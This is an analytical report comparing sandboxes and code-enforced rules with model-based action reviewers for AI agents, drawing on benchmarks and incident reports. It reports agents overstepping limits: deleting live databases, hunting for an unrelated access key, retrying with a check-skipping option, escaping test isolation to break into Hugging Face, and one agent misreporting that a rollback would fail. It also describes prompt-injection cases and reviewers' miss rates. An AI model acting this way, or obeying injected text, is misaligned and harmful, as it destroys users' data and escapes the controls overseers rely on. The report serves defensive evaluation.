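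Providers' researchers helped make this case. David C credits a 2025 paper by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. A later paper by some of the same people set out designs for different situations, and Microsoft describes it as joint work by AI companies and research institutes. University researchers with less direct commercial involvement reach similar conclusions. For example, Hong and colleagues recommend using code for any requirement that code can check.

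The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends minimal privileges, lists of forbidden actions and limits that agents can't override. But it leaves some checks to models. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

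So advisers with no product to sell also recommend that models review some actions, which counts against the idea that providers invented model review just to sell it. But the guidance doesn't show that such reviews work well, and it lists dozens of practices without ranking them. The agencies also have their own interests: they have to deal with security breaches but gain little when a company's programmers save time, so they will tend towards caution.

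### Who decides when an action can't be undone?

Advisers differ much more over serious or irreversible actions than over which control comes first.

| Adviser | Examples of serious actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues (Google) | Deleting large amounts of data, large payments, changing security settings | The user confirms |
| AWS | Changing valuable production data, starting payments, sending sensitive information outside | A person makes the final decision |
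| Microsoft | Sending an email that the AI drafted | The user, where other defences leave a risk |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | System resets, outgoing network connections, deleting critical records | A person approves in advance |
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | Leaking or deleting data, weakening security settings | A reviewing model, which takes the user's request into account |
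| Anthropic, on auto mode | Deleting files in bulk | A classifier |

Google sells models but still recommends that a person confirm these actions, so selling models doesn't by itself lead a company to recommend using a model instead. OpenAI and Anthropic were writing about coding agents, whose users may ask for many deletions and network connections in a day. The advice conflicts most on outgoing network connections, which the six agencies give as an example of where to insert a human checkpoint. OpenAI built Auto-review partly to avoid such stops.

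The agencies also advise that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval. Whether auto mode follows this advice depends on what counts as the AI system. Anthropic wrote the classifier's instructions and set the limit on refusals, but the classifier's verdicts determine when Claude Code reaches that limit and asks the user.

AWS recommends reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences, to avoid approval fatigue. A short, fixed list of actions that always go to a person would cause little fatigue, so none of these advisers needs to choose between asking about everything and asking about almost nothing. Anthropic already provides permission rules that can require approval for a tool call.

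Such a list works only for actions somebody thought to include. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that was booking a gym class. The assistant removed another customer from the waiting list and couldn't undo it. Few designers would have put waiting lists on a register of critical records, but a model that read the context might have noticed the problem. This is a good reason to use a reviewing model as well as the list.

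AWS also proposes a more gradual way to give up human approval. A customer would record the agent's recommendations, the person's decisions and the outcomes. If the agent and the person consistently agreed, the customer could switch from approving actions beforehand to checking them afterwards, one type of operation at a time, and switch back if results got worse. Some limits would stay permanently. Anthropic's new default covers many types of action at once and is based on Anthropic's own data rather than each customer's experience.

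A related disagreement is over who may make exceptions to a fixed boundary. According to Anthropic's containment paper, a process outside the sandbox in Claude Code decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can therefore get a command to run unprotected. In Cowork's original design, no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main process out of the virtual machine to make the product more reliable, but the code the agent runs stayed inside it.

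Auto-review exists to grant exceptions to the sandbox, so the sandbox's guarantee covers only commands that stay inside it. WorkOS would reject this arrangement because it holds that a model may flag, score or propose an action but must never "open the gate", since a second model is something else an attacker can talk to. WorkOS doesn't settle who should approve an action when a rule can't determine whether to allow it. If that is a person who approves nearly everything, the customer may be no safer.

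### From the engineering paper to the setup page

Product announcements give a different impression from the engineering papers. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a "middle path" with fewer interruptions than manual approval and less risk than skipping permissions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) opens with the classifier as the new default and presents it as resolving the trade-off between speed and safety. Vorwerck also writes that the classifier evaluates each action, which overstates its reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* instead explains that safety depends on deterministic limits.

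This contrast is weak evidence of bias, since any company leads with the product it is announcing, and companies that sell deterministic controls leave out caveats too. AWS advertises its policy engine as offering "Deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees". Microsoft introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit as using deterministic enforcement to address all ten agent risks on a list from OWASP, a software-security organisation. But Microsoft's security team had written in 2025 that deterministic defences weren't possible in every case.

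Setup instructions matter more, because customers follow them. A footnote in the May containment paper describes auto mode as one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". The main text is less strict, stating that the model layer has to compensate where environmental defences aren't available and that auto mode is designed for this. By September, Anthropic's documentation listed "None" as the isolation that auto mode needs.

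One can reconcile these statements by treating auto mode without a sandbox as a second-best option for people who can't easily use a sandbox, but Anthropic gives the same default to people who can. This is the clearest case in these documents of a provider's practical instructions favouring model judgment more than its engineers' advice does.

The documents don't show what caused the difference. Anthropic may have written these instructions because it had gained confidence in the classifier over the summer, worried that a compulsory sandbox would put off new users, or wanted customers to run its models for longer. Published documents also don't show what sales staff recommend in private or whether buyers read the engineering papers. Frank warnings are ambiguous evidence of good faith, because they also protect a company's reputation when a control fails.

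### Whether to use an agent at all

The agencies differ most from the sellers on whether to use a language model or agent in the first place. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model.

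The sellers are much more enthusiastic. AWS asserts that even a conservative analysis would find that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many areas. Anthropic argues in its containment paper that as agents become more capable, the drawbacks of not using them weigh heavily in favour of adoption, provided that companies can make them safe. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warns other security chiefs that refusing requests for agents leads employees to use them secretly, without monitoring. His warning is plausible, and a security chief with no commercial interest in agents might well agree.

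Still, companies that sell controls for agents, whether classifiers or policy engines, need customers to deploy agents. Mikhail is a partial exception, since Elementum can sell a workflow with little AI in it. The written advice fits a shared interest in adoption better than a simple preference for models over rules. That shared interest also helps explain why providers recommend fixed boundaries that they don't sell. Anthropic's engineers argue that limiting the damage an agent can do makes it reasonable to deploy more powerful agents, and customers who trust a sandbox will probably give the agent inside it more work.

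## Tests of fixed rules, models and human reviewers

Anthropic's case for auto mode rests mainly on comparisons between a model and people clicking through approval prompts. The best evidence for fixed rules comes from researchers who compared rules enforced in code with instructions in a prompt. Neither comparison shows whether a fixed rule would have been safer than a reviewing model. Some tests have given fixed rules and reviewing models the same cases, but those tests are small.

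### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a purpose-built environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

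The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 per cent.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor score. Even early in a session, they refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 per cent. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. The study therefore compares auto mode with tired or indifferent reviewers. That comparison seems fair for the many users who approve nearly everything, but it provides little evidence about careful ones.

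The study didn't test a sandbox either. Anthropic describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't work out how many a sandbox would have made harmless. A short list of forbidden commands might also have done well, since programmers can name many clearly dangerous commands in advance. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a control that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

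Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covered people doing their own work. But users chose their own mode, and early adopters of auto mode may have had different habits and projects. The comparison would also be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

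### How much the reviewing models miss

Anthropic's March tests included 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17 per cent). With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample shows that attentive people catch some of these actions but leaves out any that nobody noticed.

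On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate was 5.7 per cent.

Anthropic could have had fewer misses by using only the classifier's quick first stage, which missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions and 1.8 per cent of the leaks. Adding the slower second stage roughly tripled the misses but cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. An adviser with no commercial interest might well have made the same choice, because programmers tend to switch off a control that stops one harmless action in twelve. A bank might reasonably prefer to use the first stage alone because it is more cautious.

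The classifier has since improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

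OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that a control stops, so the miss rate is 100 per cent minus recall. Auto-review stopped 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The injection figure fell to 90.2 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1 per cent, but this counts a whole session as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it.

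Auto-review also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. The remaining 0.9 per cent is only a rough false alarm rate, because employees who approve requests by habit will have let through some that deserved refusal. Trębacz and colleagues don't give sample sizes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error like the one for Anthropic's 52 actions. The two companies also used different test cases, so readers can't use these numbers to rank their products.

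### 720 attacks from 72 scenarios

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with prompt injection attacks through a web browser and other tools. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

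Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts, which consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. An attack that fails once against a model will usually fail again, so the repeated runs add less evidence than new scenarios would. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the result is compatible with up to about 5 per cent of new scenarios of the same kind succeeding. If all 720 attempts were independent, that limit would be about 0.5 per cent.

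The test also gives little information about the classifier. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks (about two in 2,160) succeeded against the same generation of Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. The result mostly shows that the newest Claude models resist planted instructions by themselves, at least when the attacker has tuned the attacks on an older model. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker would use the current model. Later in August, a researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode, according to the programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

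OpenAI's results are more useful for judging the effect of adding a safeguard. In Codex's Full Access mode, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded, over three times as many as with Auto-review. But Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the lack of a sandbox may explain some of the difference. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### Requests that leave out the limits

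Miss rates are far higher when a user's request doesn't say how far the agent may go. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed. Anthropic's own figure was 17 per cent, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the different kind of work tested.

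Part of the problem was a fixed rule in auto mode that exempted edits inside the project from the classifier's review. The exemption covered 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something, and agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the expected command wasn't available. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3 per cent of the forbidden ones and blocking 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones.

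*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Qwen Code from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three reviewing models approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. The rates at which they blocked permitted and forbidden actions did not differ significantly, so they showed no clear sign of being able to tell the two apart on these tasks.

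In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent deletes a colleague's files as well as the user's, and the reviewing model approves, although the benchmark's answer key allows only the user's own files to be deleted. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these misses is a little harsh, since the reviewers had no way to know the limits. Users do know whose files they meant. The tester study couldn't measure this advantage of human approval, because Anthropic's testers had no such intentions of their own.

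Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to the user alex and the project "auth". They showed the reviewers the recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, limits stated |
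|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped much more than using a better model. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and intent, but Yang and colleagues found that switching Codex and Qwen Code to stronger reviewers did not reduce misses. With a stronger reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

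Each added sentence is close to a rule that code could enforce, because it names an area, an owner and a project, all of which a program can look up. Yang and colleagues didn't test a coded version, but a correct one should have approved none of the forbidden actions if it could identify each file's owner and the agent had no other way to delete files. The reviewing models still approved between 8 and 26 per cent of these actions. Some of Codex's errors came from how it combines its ratings. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

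The sentence stating the limits also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the three agents repeated the tasks with it included, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94 per cent of tasks, up from 25 per cent. The easiest improvement was therefore to find out what the user wanted. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, whereas real users would have to supply them.

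### Rules in code

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Sixty-one per cent gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In three sets of specific rules, they judged 74 per cent of the requirements enforceable by code: 42 of 51 for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for a car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical assistant.

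Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of the enforceable requirements. Most tested a tool's inputs, for example by checking that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Only five requirements needed code that tracks the order of events or where data came from. The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, some multi-step procedures, and words that need common sense to interpret.

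The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write one and expanded it with an automated hazard analysis. The resulting policy might differ from one a hospital would write.

They next ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with the enforceable rules also in code.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | With code | Tasks completed, prompt only | With code |
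|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | not measured | not measured |

The zeros follow from the design, because the code rejects every call that breaks an enforceable rule. They don't cover the quarter of the requirements that code can't enforce. A model also graded the car assistant's runs against its whole policy, and passed 97 per cent of those with the code in place and 83 per cent of those without it.

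The agents also finished more tasks with the code in place, which is surprising because people often expect safeguards to get in an agent's way. The improvement was statistically significant only for the car assistant and the medical assistant. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the code refuses an action and returns an error message, the agent can see what it did wrong and try again instead of finishing with the wrong result.

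Their experiment had no reviewing model, just as Anthropic's tester study had no sandbox. Their results show that code enforces rules more reliably than instructions in a prompt, which few providers would dispute. The models they tested are also old. Yang and colleagues' agents obeyed a one-sentence statement of their limits in every run, which suggests that newer models follow short, clear instructions much more reliably. Newer models may still do worse with a long policy or a customer who argues.

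In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) compared two kinds of fixed rules, logic rules and hand-coded checks, with a model given detailed written rules. Each received the same facts about 20 proposed tool uses. Some cases were harmful only in combination, such as reading a database and then posting its contents outside the company. All three got all 20 right. Without the detailed rules in its prompt, the model got 15 right, blocking four harmless cases and allowing one harmful one. A simplified version of the hand-coded checks got 12 right and allowed six harmful cases.

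This suggests that having complete rules matters more than whether code or a model applies them. The evidence is weak, because the researchers designed the 20 cases together with the rules, and nobody tried to fool the model. The study does show that a model can apply a clear policy to clear facts. But code can guarantee the same result, so a model adds little in such cases.

In a small test that included live agents, the independent researcher Dhuri (2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) placed a filter with no model in it between three coding agents and a mock service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 steps, and the filter blocked every attempt. Without the filter, similar requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs. Dhuri also tested whether a page of written rules in the project would reduce such attempts, but there were too few attempts to tell.

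### Letting a model write the rules

Writing a rule for everything an agent might do takes a lot of work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave this job to a model. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model reads the agent's instructions, its tools and the written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, the policy language from AWS.
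2. Ordinary software checks the draft for errors and contradictions, and a second model checks whether it matches the written policy. Their objections go back to the first model, which revises the draft.
3. A policy engine applies the finished rules to the agent's actions, with no model involved.

Mondl and colleagues used Carnegie Mellon's medical policy, which has 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of them by hand, and the automatic system covered more. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from the hand-coded version, the new rules blocked 42 of the 49 sessions in which a user had tried to manipulate the agent. Of the other seven, five involved no tool use and two only looked up information.

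The same rules also blocked 167 of 300 sessions with ordinary tasks, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Some of these blocks were probably right, because the policy requires the agent to confirm the patient's identity first, and it may not have done so. In a live system, the agent could have confirmed the identity after being blocked and tried again, but these sessions were recordings. The figures are therefore neither miss rates nor false alarm rates, and the researchers didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. A hospital assistant that can hardly ever update a record would be useless even if it were safe. Mondl and colleagues, who work for Sondera, a company that publishes software for enforcing such policies, found in field testing that developers turn protection off altogether when rules are too strict. Users of coding agents did much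 the same with approval prompts.

### Plans that planted text can't change

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, gives provable limits on prompt injection even though models carry out most of the task. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. *CaMeLoT*, a later paper, describes how it works. If a user asks an agent to email Bob the main points of a document, the planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the document, extracts the main points, finds Bob's address and sends the email. The second model reads the document. If the document contains the words "send this to Eve instead", they can change the text of the summary but can't add a step to the program.

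An attacker might still get a false value into the program, such as a different address for Bob. CaMeL's software therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. It checks these records against fixed policies before any tool runs. A policy could forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models and found that with its policies on, it blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The guarantee thus depends on the policies, which also seem to make the system hard to use.

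*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents that pass information to each other. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events and a step that checks plans before they run.

CaMeL has one limit that better engineering is unlikely to remove. If a user asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, following the file's instructions is the task. CaMeL's stated guarantees exclude an attack of this type, and three similar systems fail in similar cases. A person or a model has to judge what the user would have wanted in order to separate the honest instructions in such a file from the planted ones.

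### "Non-deterministic by nature"

On the day Anthropic released auto mode, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections. Results varied when Yang and colleagues showed Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times. It missed 13, then 10, then 16.

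Nobody can list in advance what a model will let through. This is a bigger problem than varying answers, since engineers can make a model more repeatable. An average miss rate is informative for accidents, because nobody is looking for the gaps. But an attacker does look for them, and can reuse a successful attack against every customer with the same reviewer. A 7 per cent miss rate on Apollo's attacks therefore doesn't mean that a determined attacker fails 93 per cent of the time.

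Defenders of model judgment can reply that rules can't detect intent, as the request to clean up old branches showed. Rules also make mistakes. In a separate test, Ravindran and Deochake compared hand-coded checks, logic rules and a model at deciding which of 16 tools an agent should be allowed to use at all. With the fullest evidence, the hand-coded checks rejected five of the eight harmless tools, while the logic rules and the model each rejected two.

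The reply is a valid objection to replacing the reviewing model with a list of rules, but Willison was asking for a sandbox. A sandbox limits what any upload can contain and where it can go, whatever the agent's reason for uploading it. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package. If a project's own instructions tell the agent to install the package, a model and most rules would treat the installation as authorised. Only a limit on what the package can reach once it runs would contain the damage.

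By August, Willison had accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. His view seems about right, since there is strong evidence that a model does better than an inattentive person but almost none that it can replace a sandbox.

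### Which control suits which task

*From Alignment to Access Control*, by the IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026), separates strict policies, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as preventing hateful speech. Code can enforce a strict policy, but a fuzzy one needs a model. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for the mistake of relying on a model to follow a strict policy.

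Fixed rules are safer than a model's judgment for an agent with a narrow job and written limits, such as one that handles refunds or flight bookings. A model is still useful for the roughly one quarter of requirements that code can't enforce, such as not making things up. A provider that recommended a model alone for this work would be giving poor advice.

Coding agents need both a sandbox and a classifier, since each can stop harm that the other lets through. Fixed rules alone would probably not have been safer than auto mode for most users, because the rules people wrote often allowed any Python program to run. But auto mode is almost certainly safer in a sandbox than without one. Nobody has published a measurement of the difference, although Anthropic could have measured it by running its 1,053 commands in a sandbox.

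When a user delegates a vague task, such as cleaning up old files, neither kind of control works well until the user has set the limits. The agent could ask one question at the start and turn the answer into a rule for the rest of the session. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, but they didn't measure how often an agent would have to interrupt.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when those actions change live systems that a company depends on. An engineer who gets two prompts a week about a database they are responsible for may do much better than the participants in the tester study, who saw dozens of prompts about somebody else's code. A fixed rule would have to trigger those two prompts, because no prompt appears when a classifier misses a dangerous action.

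## What incident reports show about each kind of control

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. Both the freeze and the instructions were only text for the model to read, and the agent could write to the live database during development work. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to that excessive access.

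A simple fixed rule would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code, according to Fortune (2025). With that mode, a code freeze would no longer depend on the agent following instructions.

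### The key in an unrelated file

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, even though the agent was working in a separate test environment. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, hit a login problem during a routine task. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, then searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had rules against destructive actions, but they were instructions to the model.

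This is one of the better-documented cases because the cloud host, Railway, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that Railway's programming interface accepted the key and deleted the volume immediately, with no option to undo it. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway recovered the data and now applies the same delay to deletions through its programming interface.

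The two accounts conflict over whether PocketOS could have used a narrower key. Crane writes that Railway's keys all had blanket authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered keys limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower key might not have helped. Crane had created PocketOS's key to manage internet domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, a key limited to the live environment could perhaps still have deleted its data. The 48-hour delay works regardless of which key the agent finds.

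Human approval might also have stopped the deletion. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, argues that agent tools do ask for approval, but that people like the PocketOS team turn this protection off. Crane's post doesn't make clear whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command.

Neither account mentions a reviewing model, so the two cases provide little evidence about that kind of control. They are evidence against relying on prompt instructions, which Hong and colleagues had already shown in tests to be weak.

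### Anthropic's pasted request and approved address

Anthropic has reported a failure of each kind of control. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested the company's defences by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's saved cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent complied 24 times.

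Anthropic explains that its model-based defences judge an action by what the user wants, and here the user, an employee, had entered the request. An approval prompt would probably not have helped much either, because the employee already trusted the email. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have worked.

That conclusion may now be slightly too strong. Anthropic ran the exercise a month before it released auto mode, and doesn't mention a classifier reviewing these runs. Auto mode's hard denies now cover sending secrets outside, so the classifier might catch a prompt like this one. But it would have to recognise what the step was doing, and an attacker would try to disguise it. A limit on which files the agent can open works equally well whether or not the request is disguised.

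The other failure involved Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only a fixed list of internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't run without it. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. The software allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

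Model judgment failed first in this case, because the agent followed instructions hidden in a file. The fixed boundary, which is meant to contain such mistakes, then failed too. Anthropic repaired it with a stricter fixed rule: requests to its service must carry the credential of the user's own session. Code is well suited to this check because a credential either matches or doesn't.

Anthropic now regards permission to contact an address as permission to use everything the service at that address can do. This makes a list of approved addresses much harder to write than it looks, because a company that permits 50 outside services would need to know whether any of them lets a stranger receive files.

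Deterministic controls have also failed in more ordinary ways. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's own files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project, so a more careful user couldn't have prevented it. Anthropic changed the order of the steps so that the user's agreement comes first.

A fixed boundary is software, and a capable model may find a flaw in it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models being tested with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it then tightened the isolation and put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. People also misjudged the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging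 Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

### Commands that delete more than they seem to

In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every file he owned on his system, even though approval prompts were on. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes his bug report. Claude Code's permission system didn't detect that the command would delete far more than its text suggested, and Wolak approved it.

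A classifier seems to have made a similar mistake in July 2026. Claude Code was clearing temporary files for the Mythic Society, a historical society in Bengaluru, when a punctuation error in a command widened the deletion to the whole system. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the society lost about 15 per cent of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites. The agent noticed files disappearing and tried to stop the deletion, but the classifier blocked it twice, apparently because stopping running programs looked like interference with the user's work. The deletion continued for four minutes until the project's director shut the system down by hand.

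This account is a blog's retelling of the director's bug report, and it gives only one side because Anthropic had not replied to the director by early September. If it is accurate, the classifier's false alarms did more harm than false alarms usually do, because they blocked the emergency stop. Most tests count a false alarm as an inconvenience to a programmer.

A fixed rule that searched commands for dangerous text could easily have made the same mistake as Wolak and the classifier, because the real target of the deletion appeared only when the computer interpreted the command. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempted deletion as the command runs. If the agent had been able to write only to the folder it was cleaning, the rest of the archive would very probably have survived.

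### What auto mode stopped inside Anthropic

In its August announcement, Anthropic describes three harmful actions that its employees' agents attempted and auto mode blocked. A fixed rule could have stopped each of them, but the drawbacks would have differed.

| What the agent tried to do | A fixed rule that could have stopped it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site, after an upload to an internal drive failed | Block uploads to public sites | Also blocks code that the company wants to publish |
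| Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a server cluster) and delete resources that training jobs were using | Limit how many an agent can stop or delete at once | Gets in the way of large clean-ups, and an agent could work in batches |
| Assign a role with full administrative control, when asked for read-only access to billing | Forbid agents to assign administrator roles | Very little |

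Code is clearly suited to stopping an agent from granting the administrator role. Hardly any company would want an agent to hand out full control of its cloud account unasked, and the cloud provider's permission system can forbid it. The case for a model is stronger for the internal report that was made public, because preventing that required recognising that the report was internal and that the user hadn't asked to publish it.

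The three cases together support the classifier more strongly than any one does alone, because one model caught three unrelated mistakes without anyone having to predict each one. A security team could write rules for all three in an afternoon, but only if it had anticipated the mistakes.

In each case, after auto mode stopped an action, the agent found a safer approach or consulted the user. The cases don't show how much harm auto mode prevented. Anthropic doesn't mention whether another control, such as the limits on each employee's account, would have stopped the same actions.

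An earlier example suggests that an agent can sometimes get round a fixed check. In March, Anthropic described an agent whose command to deploy software failed a safety check. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, but the classifier blocked the second attempt. The check would have been enough if the agent had been unable to skip it.

### Getting the data back

The severity of the harm in these cases depended less on which control failed than on whether anybody could undo the action. Lemkin recovered the Replit data, even though the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Railway restored PocketOS's database. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes and his current syllabus after he asked it to renumber pages,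 and that the files were recovered through Dropbox. The Mythic Society had no adequate backup and is now spending about $18,000 on better ones.

A delay before permanent deletion is a particularly useful deterministic control because neither a programmer nor a model has to tell good deletions from bad ones. It uses some storage and rarely interrupts the agent. It can't help with leaks, though, because nobody can recall the credentials in the February exercise or the documents uploaded from Cowork once an attacker has them. A control has to stop leaks like these before they happen.

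### 188 failures out of how many?

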